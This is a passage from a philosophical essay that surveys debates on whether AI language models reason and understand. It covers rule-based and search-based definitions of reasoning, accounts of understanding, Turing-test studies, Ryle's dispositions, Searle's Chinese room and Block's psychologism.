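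The best solution is probably to fix the rules in advance. Lawrence and Maasch ask researchers to define the rules for each problem, and their checklist also calls for a process that is useful and not trivial. If the rules are those of arithmetic, the program that always answers "4" is not applying them. If they are Newton's laws, EQUATION is reasoning and LOOK-UP is not. But the definition leaves the choice of rules to the researcher, so two researchers could agree on every fact about how a system works and still disagree about whether it reasons.

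Nwadike and colleagues propose a rival definition that directly excludes look-up tables. They define reasoning as a form of search, following John Locke, who described the mind searching through intermediate ideas when it cannot compare two ideas directly. The procedure takes several steps, and its structure depends on how difficult the problem is. They contrast this with memorisation and comprehension, which can give correct answers without such a procedure. A look-up table does not meet their definition because it does the same thing however hard the question is.

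Lawrence and Maasch reply that search often helps with reasoning but isn't the same as reasoning. They cite the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who pointed out that we can describe a theorem-proving program either as searching for a proof or as accumulating consequences of its axioms. Simon associated search with discovery and reasoning with proof. Their reply seems right about easy cases. The woman in the rain example hardly had to search for her conclusion, but most people would still say she reasoned.

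### What the appendix concludes about next-token prediction

An appendix to the longer paper applies the definition to a very simple language model, which works by counting words. Suppose "to" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "be" comes next 120 times. The model then gives "be" a probability of 0.12 after "to". It adds the most probable word to the text and repeats the procedure from there. In Lawrence and Maasch's terms, the opening words are the evidence, each new word is the current belief, and the probability formulas are the rules.

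They conclude that this model reasons validly, even when it produces a false sentence, because it applies its formulas exactly and its rules concern which words are likely, not which sentences are true. They describe large language models as a more complex case of next-token prediction. They think the important question is whether such rules suit the purpose, and that a user who needs true sentences would have to add constraints.

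Many readers would have expected this model to be the standard example of a zombie. The conclusion also seems to apply to any modern language model. After training, the network computes a fixed function from the text so far to the probabilities of the next token. If that function can serve as a rule, the model reasons validly about which token comes next, no matter how badly it does arithmetic.

It does not follow that the model reasons about arithmetic, which would require it to apply the rules of addition when it adds 47 and 38. Lawrence and Maasch's definition is therefore much more useful for asking whether a system applies a particular set of rules than for asking whether it reasons at all. The narrower question is close to the one Linzen wanted answered, which was whether a system applies an algorithm reliably.

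### Whether people meet the standard

Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about reasoning in people, but a definition that excluded most human reasoning would be hard to accept. People often fail to apply logical rules exactly. In the Wason selection task, they see four cards showing, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but many people miss the 7. Millière and Buckner note that people find the task easier in familiar terms, such as checking for underage drinkers. Someone who applied the logical rule exactly should do equally well on both versions.

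If a pupil adds two numbers and forgets to carry the one, most of us would say that she reasoned and made a mistake. On Lawrence and Maasch's definition, the faulty step was not reasoning by the rules of addition, because it did not apply them validly. We could say instead that she exactly applied a different rule, one without carrying, but any error can be redescribed this way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account handles the case better, because it allows a mind to have a rule and often fail to conform to it.

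Some work in computer science loosens the requirement that premises be true but still emphasises rules. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) treats reasoning as chaining together rules that a system has learned separately. For example, people and language models can both work out whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine without having been taught the answer. Such a chain is sound as long as the learned rules hold across the situations the system deals with, including those it reaches partway through the chain. This suits human rules of thumb, which are reliable in familiar situations but not everywhere, though it doesn't account for mistakes in applying a rule, such as a pupil forgetting to carry in addition. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) also describes reasoning as chaining, with a different update rule for each kind of reasoning, but holds that nobody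 has a satisfactory definition of human reasoning.

### Replies to critics in machine learning

Lawrence and Maasch expect resistance from their own field, where many people think that rule-based AI has failed. Rules dominated early AI research, but rule-based systems were hard to extend, and networks trained on more and more data eventually overtook them. Lawrence and Maasch reply that a system can learn its rules, so people don't have to write them by hand. They also deny that the older methods failed. Lean is a rule-based system, and AlphaProof, which solves olympiad-level mathematics problems, combines rule-based methods with a neural network. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this reply fairly well. Language models found the proofs, but people trust the proofs largely because rule-based programs checked every step.

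Other critics say that only performance matters. Lawrence and Maasch partly agree. They think a reasoning zombie will be good enough for some jobs, but they want a valid process where rare cases, deliberate attacks or serious harm are a concern, as in medicine and policing. They add that any field that needs correctness also needs validity, because reasoning can't be sound unless it is valid.

That last step needs more support. Soundness includes validity by definition, but a hospital wants correct diagnoses, and a process that isn't valid can produce those. The better argument is that a system that applies a rule exactly will keep working on patients unlike those in the test, provided the rule is right for them. A valid program can still be dangerous if, for example, it flawlessly applies an outdated dosage formula.

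### Højer's case against the word

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would rather stop using the word "reasoning" for language models than fix its definition. Højer finds the definitions in language research unclear and inconsistent with how the models work. An influential 2023 survey, for example, defines reasoning as thinking logically and systematically, but also allows an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense. Højer then traces how researchers began to call language models "reasoners" when the models wrote out intermediate steps, so that in practice the word came to refer to a format of output, although the definitions describe a logical process.

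Other papers support the complaint. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) first describes reasoning as a logical and systematic process, then formalises it as generating text in response to a prompt, through possible intermediate texts. The formula does not require the intermediate text to be logical. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers observe reasoning in language models mainly through the models' behaviour.

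Højer's positive argument describes a language model as a Markov kernel. In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the present state. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so its present state is the tokens it is reading, and the kernel is the function that assigns each state a set of probabilities for the next token. Because the vocabulary is also limited, there are finitely many states. The kernel could in principle be written out as an extremely large table, though the network computes each entry as required.

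Højer then proposes two measures of how logical such a kernel is. First, the model's probabilities should move by no more than a small amount, ε, under changes that should make no logical difference, such as replacing rain and streets with invented things. Second, given the premises of a rule such as modus ponens, the model should put a probability of at least 1 − δ on the conclusion. If it gives "the street is wet" a probability of 0.97 after the two premises, then δ must be at least 0.03. For a perfectly logical model, ε and δ would both be zero.

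Training rewards the model for matching the statistics of its training text, not for either of these. Højer therefore argues that any logic in the model is an approximate regularity inherited from the data, with no guarantee of consistency. Højer suggests saying "inference" instead, in the statistical sense of predicting from a sample, but this would do little to end the confusion because philosophers use "inference" to mean drawing conclusions from premises.

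Højer uses much the same mathematics as Lawrence and Maasch but reaches the opposite conclusion. Højer denies that language models reason, partly because they are Markov models. Lawrence and Maasch say that the word-counting model in their appendix reasons validly, though it is also a Markov model. They require only that a model apply its own rules exactly, while Højer asks whether it follows the rules of logic.

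### What a description of the model leaves out

Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for any claim that language models cannot have some ability because their operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. The same objection applies to Højer's argument if "merely a Markov kernel" is the reason given. A computer running Lean also has finitely many states, and each one depends only on the one before and any new input. It fits the description of a Markov process, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, and it applies the rules of logic exactly. So we cannot use that description alone to distinguish a system that reasons from one that doesn't.

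The point about training is stronger, but it is open to Millière and Buckner's objection that a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. A model could learn to follow logic even if its objective doesn't enforce it. Grzankowski (2024) similarly argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that users would not be satisfied with just any next token, and that "next-token prediction" does not explain how a model arrives at a suitable one.

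This reply defeats an argument that models *cannot* reason, but it is not evidence that they do. Højer also cites experiments in which models changed their answers after irrelevant changes to a question. This is the right kind of evidence, although it concerns models from 2025 and earlier. Højer concedes that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure. His two measures would help investigate this, even though he thinks they would show only how stable a model's predictions are.

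### Simulated reasoning

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept much of what sceptics say about how models work but still conclude that the models reason. They think reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud and do not understand the concepts involved. But they argue that the models also use what they have written to try out approaches and correct mistakes, which lets them reach solutions they did not have at the start. Critics called earlier language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombined words by probability without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think the comparison no longer fits, because a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances.

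Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through "one's own intellectual capacity", and hold that this can be purely behavioural. They argue mainly from how people reason. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults often use a method successfully without understanding why it works. If we call that reasoning in a person, Kempt and Lavie see no good reason not to call it reasoning in a machine. Calling a machine's reasoning "simulated" is not a decisive objection, because simulating something sometimes produces the real thing, as when a simulated calculation gives a real sum.

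Kempt and Lavie regard simulated reasoning as only part of what people can do, and as brittle. A model without common sense or experience of the world may not notice that a conclusion is absurd, and one wrong step can invalidate everything that follows. Lawrence and Maasch could agree with this description and call the same system a zombie. The two pairs disagree about whether the behaviour is enough to count as reasoning, but both expect a system that only imitates reasoning to fail where a sound process would not.

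Kempt and Lavie's definition is the easiest of these to apply, since a tester can give the model new problems. It also seems to exclude a look-up table, which produces no new information. However, the tester would have to know whether a solution was new to the model or pieced together from solutions in its training text, and whether piecing them together counts as the model's own intellectual capacity. Bubeck and Kambhampati could answer these questions differently for the same solution.

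## What would it be for a machine to understand something?

Kempt and Lavie hold that reasoning models reason without understanding the concepts involved, so they must mean different things by "reasoning" and "understanding". Philosophers who write about understanding usually start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces. You can learn that it is raining by opening your eyes and still know very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding has more structure, and it comes in degrees because a person may grasp more or fewer of the connections.

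The philosopher James Woodward replaces the metaphor of "seeing" with the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" A car mechanic who understands engines can say what else will change in an engine if one part changes, and what will stay the same. She can also make sense of an engine she has never worked on.

A machine can answer such questions too, but Woodward's version doesn't settle whether right answers are all there is to understanding or only a sign of it. Chen and colleagues organise the possible views around this question. On model-based accounts, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, and on ability-based accounts, it depends on what the system can do. Either kind of account may also require conscious experience or the right kind of history. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these views and allow that different ones may suit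 different purposes. But they expect a good account to explain what, if anything, is wrong with LOOK-UP. LOOK-UP reads distances from a table of measured falls and scores higher than EQUATION, which calculates them as ½*gt*².

### What a system has inside it

On model-based accounts, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. LOOK-UP may store 4.9 metres beside one second and 19.6 metres beside two, but nothing in it represents that doubling the time quadruples the distance. The programs would differ in this way even if they gave the same answer to every question anyone asked them.

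Many philosophers treat human understanding as a kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of explanations or of what depends on what. Knowledge normally requires belief, which AI systems may lack. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that, in machines, a representation with the same explanatory content could take the place of belief.

The main objection is that the right internal structure might have no effect on a system's behaviour. Suppose research showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but he often misapplied it. Most of us would hesitate to say that he understood the law. A program could likewise contain EQUATION's formula in code that never runs, and take all its answers from LOOK-UP's table.

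A defender can reply that the system must also use the structure to produce its answers. This answers the objection about the unused formula, but it makes what the system does part of the account. It also makes the account harder to apply, because an investigator would have to find the structure in a network and then show that the network uses it.

### What a system can do

On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on which abilities matter. LOOK-UP does better on the original assessment. EQUATION does better if the questions include times missing from the table, and better still on Woodward's kind of question, such as how far the object would have fallen on the moon. A user can put the moon's weaker gravity into EQUATION's formula, but LOOK-UP has only measurements from Earth.

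Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, make the ability-based view precise by saying that a system functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. Chess programs have met this standard for years. Goldstein and Stanovsky also observe that researchers tend to stop using a task as a measure of understanding once machines have mastered it, as they did with chess and then with Go. These researchers may never have thought that playing well was the same as understanding, or they may just have wanted a harder test.

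In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) hold that a set of pairs fully describes a system's understanding of something, each pair made up of some relevant inputs and the output the system produces from them. They set no threshold that a system must reach to count as understanding. A "verifier", who may be a person or another machine, decides which inputs are relevant, so the verifier's own ignorance can distort the result. For example, someone who can't tell English from French might watch the chatbot Claude respond to French sentences and conclude that it understands English.

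An ability also covers more cases than anyone has observed. If EQUATION predicts well for objects falling in a vacuum, we might say that it understands falling objects, or only that it understands medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum, since it would be badly wrong about a feather dropped from a window. Further tests can narrow down what it understands, but they can't cover every case. Chen and colleagues think this is one reason to look inside a system even if we only care about what it can do, because its workings may give us reason to expect it to keep performing well.

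### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* combines the two accounts. He describes a fellow graduate student who prepared for a logic exam by memorising an entire proof. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician needs to remember only the proof's structure and the rules of the system, because she can work out the rest. Wilkenfeld claims that understanding is having a compact core of this kind and being able to unpack it.

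By his definition, one person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

Wilkenfeld measures how short a description is using minimum description length, an idea from statistics. It adds the length of a general hypothesis about the data to the length of the data when restated using that hypothesis. Suppose LOOK-UP's table lists 1,000 distances of four digits each, or 4,000 digits in all. If ½*gt*² comes close enough that each distance needs only a one-digit correction, the formula and corrections together take little more than 1,000 digits. The formula also gives distances for times that nobody has measured. So EQUATION has the better claim to understanding, even though accuracy also counts in Wilkenfeld's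 definition and EQUATION is slightly wrong about real falls because it doesn't store the corrections.

Wilkenfeld admits that one case is awkward for his view. A simple curve runs near 22 data points, and a much more complicated curve fits them more closely. Recording the points with the simple curve also means recording its errors, so the complicated curve may give the shorter record, but it will probably predict new points badly. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve gives a better understanding of the 22 points alone. He holds that the simple curve gives a better understanding of their place in the wider world, which is usually what we want. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could draw the same distinction in their disagreement.

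Extending the definition to machines is harder, because Wilkenfeld ties it to what human minds can use. If a proof happens to contain a run of similar symbols, a computer could save space by recording the pattern, which would compress the proof without understanding it. Wilkenfeld answers that people hardly ever remember proofs this way, but a machine might.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a related account that covers both machines and people. A system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the target, is stably linked to the target and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance. A system that has only memorised its data therefore has no understanding.

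Freeborn argues that neural networks often do understand things in this sense, but in a fractured way. A common type of network computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at their edges. Suppose one learned from falls of up to ten seconds. Its graph of distance against time would be a chain of short straight lines close to the true curve. It could fill the gaps in LOOK-UP's table, but beyond the last bend its line would stay straight while the true curve kept getting steeper. Freeborn hypothesizes that machine understanding generally consists of pieces that are each reliable within limits and rarely come together into a few principles. This would help explain why the same model can outdo people at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones.

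### The octopus, and the history of words

Some people think that to understand something, a system must also have acquired its structure or abilities through some connection with that thing. Chen and colleagues describe a system that sorts photographs and labels some of them "class 949". We can find out what the label is about by checking what the training images for that class showed, which was strawberries.

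LOOK-UP does well by this standard, because its entries come from measurements of real objects falling through air. But this history connects it only with those falls, which is no reason to say that it understands gravity. Chen and colleagues don't specify where EQUATION's formula came from, though it probably derives from measurements. If a program had produced the formula by combining symbols at random, this standard would imply that EQUATION did not understand falling objects, even though all its answers would be the same.

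Philosophers disagree about whether a person can come to understand something through similar luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Kvanvig's case of a history book full of errors, which the reader's dyslexia miraculously turns into truths. Kvanvig thinks the reader could come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard disagrees because he thinks understanding has to come from a reliable source or method.

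Two systems that are identical now but have different pasts pose a further difficulty. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, from many conversations. Another person, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in the same state, but the system has never met her. If history matters, the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., even though it would treat them equally well tomorrow. On that view, a second therapist that had learned from Alex B. instead would understand her but not Alex, despite being identical to the first.

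*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument of this kind, that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, which pairs each expression in *E* with the communicative intents in *I* that people can use it to convey. Understanding an expression, on their account, is working out the speaker's intent from it. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.

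Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller expect any system that has learned only from text to fail in the same way sooner or later.

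Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models have done much better at questions about physical things. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that ChatGPT gives sensible advice on how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. In 2023, a model trained only on text drew a recognisable sheep by writing graphics commands. Bender and Koller had considered whether the octopus could keep giving convincing replies if it saw enough text, and argued that it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But it might learn a general procedure from regularities in the messages, much as EQUATION's formula replaces an endless table.

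The argument also applies to fewer systems than it may seem to. Bender and Koller direct it at systems trained only to predict text, and they accept that a system might learn meaning from training data that also connected words with other things, such as photographs. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the octopus to stand for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, but developers had also trained those models on people's judgements of their answers.

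*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) makes a different criticism, that Bender and Koller's definition already excludes systems that deal only with the form of language. If the argument rested on the definition alone, no performance by the octopus could count against it. But Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will fail when A needs practical help, and that prediction can be tested.

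Another reply is that the text itself connects a model to the world, through the people who wrote it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It said that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete, but Gödel did that. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of somebody else. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

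A language model trained on Luke's sentence has the same link to Peano if it belongs to the community too. It may not belong if it can't intend to use words as other speakers do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it can, but warn against asking more of models than we ask of children. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's words can refer even if the model is not a member of the community. Even when a very simple program copies the word "Shakespeare" from its training text, the copied word refers to Shakespeare, because a causal chain leads back to whoever first wrote it.

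These arguments make a good case that a model's words can be about the world, but referring to something requires very little understanding of it. Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. Bender and Koller claimed that a model cannot *learn* what words mean from text, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they are addressing a different question.

### Whether understanding requires consciousness

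Some kinds of understanding seem to depend on what a person has felt. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't felt love, even though she knows the word. Experience may also deepen our understanding of plain facts. Someone who knows that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth can still understand the difference better after seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

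Goldstein and Stanovsky think that disagreement about consciousness underlies the debate over whether language models understand. They imagine a chatbot, Z, that excels on every language test anyone will ever devise, apparently without having any experiences. People who say that Z understands mean functional understanding, while those who say it doesn't, according to Goldstein and Stanovsky, require conscious understanding, defined as functional understanding plus subjective experience. They place John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, in the tradition that requires conscious understanding.

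Someone might object that whether Z understands depends on how it works, and that an immense look-up table would not understand. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z couldn't be a look-up table, because there are endlessly many meaningful texts and a physical computer can store only finitely many, so a table would fail somewhere that a person would not. The argument doesn't rule out other ways to build Z, and a supporter of a model-based account could hold that some of them would understand and others would not, without appealing to consciousness.

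The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. People often wrongly think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, which is good evidence that the feeling isn't sufficient. These mistakes are much weaker evidence about whether a being with no experiences could understand anything, because everyone who makes them is conscious. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, de Regt and his colleagues have begun to study whether one benchmark could measure degrees of understanding in both people and machines.

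"Understanding" covers several things, so the question may have no single answer. Defays reports that the philosopher David Chalmers separates being able to explain something, being able to use it, and having the experience of understanding it. A machine without consciousness could do the first two. Chen and colleagues suggest that even for love, experience might only be a means to understanding. People may need to have felt love to form a good internal model of it, but understanding love would then consist in having the model.

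Anyone who does require experience has no accepted way to measure it. A system's own answer is poor evidence either way, because developers train systems such as ChatGPT not to claim consciousness. When asked in February 2026 whether it understood the text it generated, ChatGPT answered, "No. I predict patterns based on training data." The requirement also doesn't explain what is wrong with LOOK-UP in particular. Presumably neither LOOK-UP nor EQUATION experiences anything, so by this standard neither understands falling objects.

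### Assessing a particular claim

Chen and colleagues write claims about understanding in the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target it is supposed to understand. They distinguish four levels of system. A *base system* is a general technique, such as large language models as a class. A *trained system* is a particular finished model. An *embedded system* is a trained system that can draw on outside resources while it works, such as the internet or a person's instructions. A *distributed system* is the whole combination considered as a unit, which might understand something none of its parts understands. The same levels apply to people. We can ask whether a graduate understands logic when she has pencil and paper, or whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

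People can easily argue past each other by choosing different levels. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is bad at explaining or recognising safe driving but has an excellent driving record because he follows the instructions from his car's safety system. The system cannot drive without him. We could say that Bob and the car together understand safe driving, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this hides how much he depends on the system.

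Chen and colleagues recommend assessing a claim in five steps:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify the target.
3. Say which notion of understanding the claim uses.
4. Check that the evidence fits that notion and justifies the scope of the claim. If it doesn't, narrow the claim.
5. Give a verdict.

Suppose a company tells a clinic that its therapy chatbot understands anxiety, and offers excellent benchmark scores as evidence. The clinic first has to ask which system the company tested. If the clinic plans to give the chatbot access to patients' notes and have a human therapist supervise it, scores for the model alone are for a different system. It's also unclear what the chatbot is supposed to understand, since "anxiety" might mean the symptoms and treatments listed in a textbook or what makes a particular patient anxious.

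At the third step, the company's evidence suggests an ability-based notion of understanding, and the ability that matters to the clinic is helping anxious people. At the fourth, the clinic finds that the benchmark consists of written questions about symptoms and treatments, so the scores support only the narrower claim that the model by itself can answer such questions well. The clinic can accept that claim without deciding whether the chatbot understands its patients. The clinic might run a supervised trial to find out. However well the patients did, the trial would not satisfy a doctor who thinks nobody can understand anxiety without having felt it.

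## Is the right behaviour enough, whatever produces it?

That doctor takes one side in an old dispute about minds in general. Some philosophers hold that a machine with the right behaviour would have everything that matters, while others think it might have no mind.

### Descartes and Turing

In 1637 René Descartes proposed a way to tell people from machines built to imitate them. He allowed that a machine might produce words, and might even cry out that it was hurt when you touched it in a certain place. But he thought it could never "give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence" (in the translation Millière and Buckner quote), which even the dullest person can do. He argued that reason works in every situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, and no machine could have enough parts for every situation.

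Descartes predicted that no machine could give meaningful answers to whatever was said to it. Language models now do so for almost anything, so his prediction has failed, but that doesn't settle whether they have minds. Descartes treated conversation as evidence of a mind, and it was good evidence only if he was right that a machine without reason couldn't converse. One could now conclude either that the models have reason or that conversation takes less reason than he supposed.

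In 1950, Alan Turing also chose conversation, but he used it to replace the question of whether machines can think. He began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a computer taking the man's part, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

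Turing probably didn't intend the imitation game as an operational definition of thinking, though many people have read it that way. He called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that the game was never a test of intelligence and that Turing was describing how we come to judge something intelligent. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. He also accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the game, so he can't have meant that passing is necessary for thinking. He does seem to have regarded passing as good enough. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, read him as offering a criterion by which a computer that does well in the game can think.

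### How language models do in Turing tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave interrogators five minutes to chat with a person and a language model and then decide which was the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time. Both models were told to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and models did much worse without those instructions. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 15-minute games and with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 as the machine in 41 per cent of the games, still worse than guessing.

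A model has also passed in Finnish, where the researchers expected imitation to be harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final answers were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With only 36 games, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine.

Temtsin and colleagues object that nobody had followed Turing's instructions. Earlier experimenters limited the time, which Turing never did, and compared the machine with chance instead of with the man in the original game. Temtsin and colleagues ran the original man-woman game and the computer version 37 times each, without a time limit. GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's measure, because interrogators identified it correctly in 36 games, taking about 14 minutes on average, but told the man from the woman in only 16.

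This is weak evidence about later models. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and its instructions told it to write formally and in no more than two sentences, which is a poor way to imitate a student. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed, but in their own data, game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The choice of model and character may explain more of the difference.

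Whether a system passes the test also depends on the judge. Rapaport borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and treats the answer as they would a person's has in effect passed the chatbot, while an expert looking for weaknesses may fail it. If thinking consisted in passing the test, whether a machine thinks would depend on who was questioning it.

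### Ryle's dispositions

One way to depend less on a particular test is to define intelligence by what a system would do across many situations. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle took this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A marksman who hits the bull's-eye once may have been lucky, so we judge his skill by whether he can do it again when the wind picks up or the target moves. Ryle held that the skill consists in such dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain conditions. Calling glass brittle means that it breaks easily, and Ryle did not think brittleness was a separate thing inside the glass that made it break. He thought it equally mistaken to look for intelligence in a hidden process behind intelligent behaviour.

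He supported this with a regress argument much like the one in Lewis Carroll's dialogue. If people could act intelligently only by first thinking intelligently about what to do, that thinking would need earlier intelligent thinking, and nobody could begin.

Ryle's view requires more than a good performance in a five-minute chat. A model that answers a question correctly but fails when someone rewords it is like a marksman who can hit the target only on still days. But a follower of Ryle could change their mind about a machine only because of more behaviour, actual or possible. A description of the machine's internals would matter only as evidence of how it would behave.

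### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that no amount of behaviour is enough. Searle published it in 1980, in response to researchers who said that their programs literally understood the sentences they responded to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his later summary, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A man who knows only English sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English for handling them.
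2. People outside pass in symbols that are, unknown to him, questions in Chinese. By following the book, he passes out symbols that are correct answers, so the people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker.
3. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man doesn't have. It too handles symbols by their form alone.
5. So no computer understands Chinese just because it runs the right program.

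Searle had in mind programs made of explicit rules, but his Chinese room argument does not depend on that. A language model's answers come from a very long series of multiplications and additions, which the man in the room could in principle do by hand, presumably still without learning any Chinese.

The most popular reply to Searle, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the book and the boxes of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

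Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man's head would then contain two sets of abilities, and that his honest "I don't know any Chinese" would describe only one of them. The philosopher David Cole argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such cases. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious but doesn't understand English. The neurons would find it incredible that their signals to one another could produce an understanding of English, even though Cole does understand it.

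Cole's example shows that a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands, so Searle needs a further reason to get from step 3 to step 5. But the example doesn't show that the system in the room understands anything. In a Soviet story of 1961, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium each do small calculations and pass on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. A supporter of the systems reply would say that the students played the role of neurons, so their failure to understand the sentence doesn't show that the whole system failed to understand it.

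Other critics grant that the man and his book don't understand Chinese but propose putting the program in a robot. With cameras and arms, the robot could connect the symbol for "hamburger" with actual hamburgers, the kind of connection Bender and Koller's octopus lacked. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, and that the man could unknowingly move the robot's arm by passing other symbols out. He added that critics who make this "robot reply" concede his main point, since they admit that handling symbols is not enough without some connection to the world. He is right about the concession, but the rest of his answer again relies on what the man in the room knows, so it will not convince anyone who accepts the systems reply.

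Searle also defended step 5 by arguing that programs work only with the form of symbols, that minds have meanings, and that nobody can get meaning from form alone. He thought brains produce understanding through their particular biology, and that a computer can only simulate this process, just as it can simulate a storm without making anything wet. No conversation could have changed his mind, because his argument already assumed that the answers were perfect. He would have needed evidence that a machine had the same causal powers that produce understanding in brains, but nobody knows what those powers are or how to look for them. The computer scientist Hector Levesque has challenged step 2 instead, asking whether any book that a person could actually use would give the right answers without teaching that person Chinese.

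### Block's machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, also concludes that behaviour is not enough, but he leaves open the possibility that running the right program could make a computer intelligent. He calls his conclusion psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

Block makes the behavioural view as strong as he can before attacking it. The simplest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test, which would make the test infallible. A better version defines it as a disposition to pass, which allows for lucky passes and occasional failures.

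But the definition still depends on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or be fooled by a stupid one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might print "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

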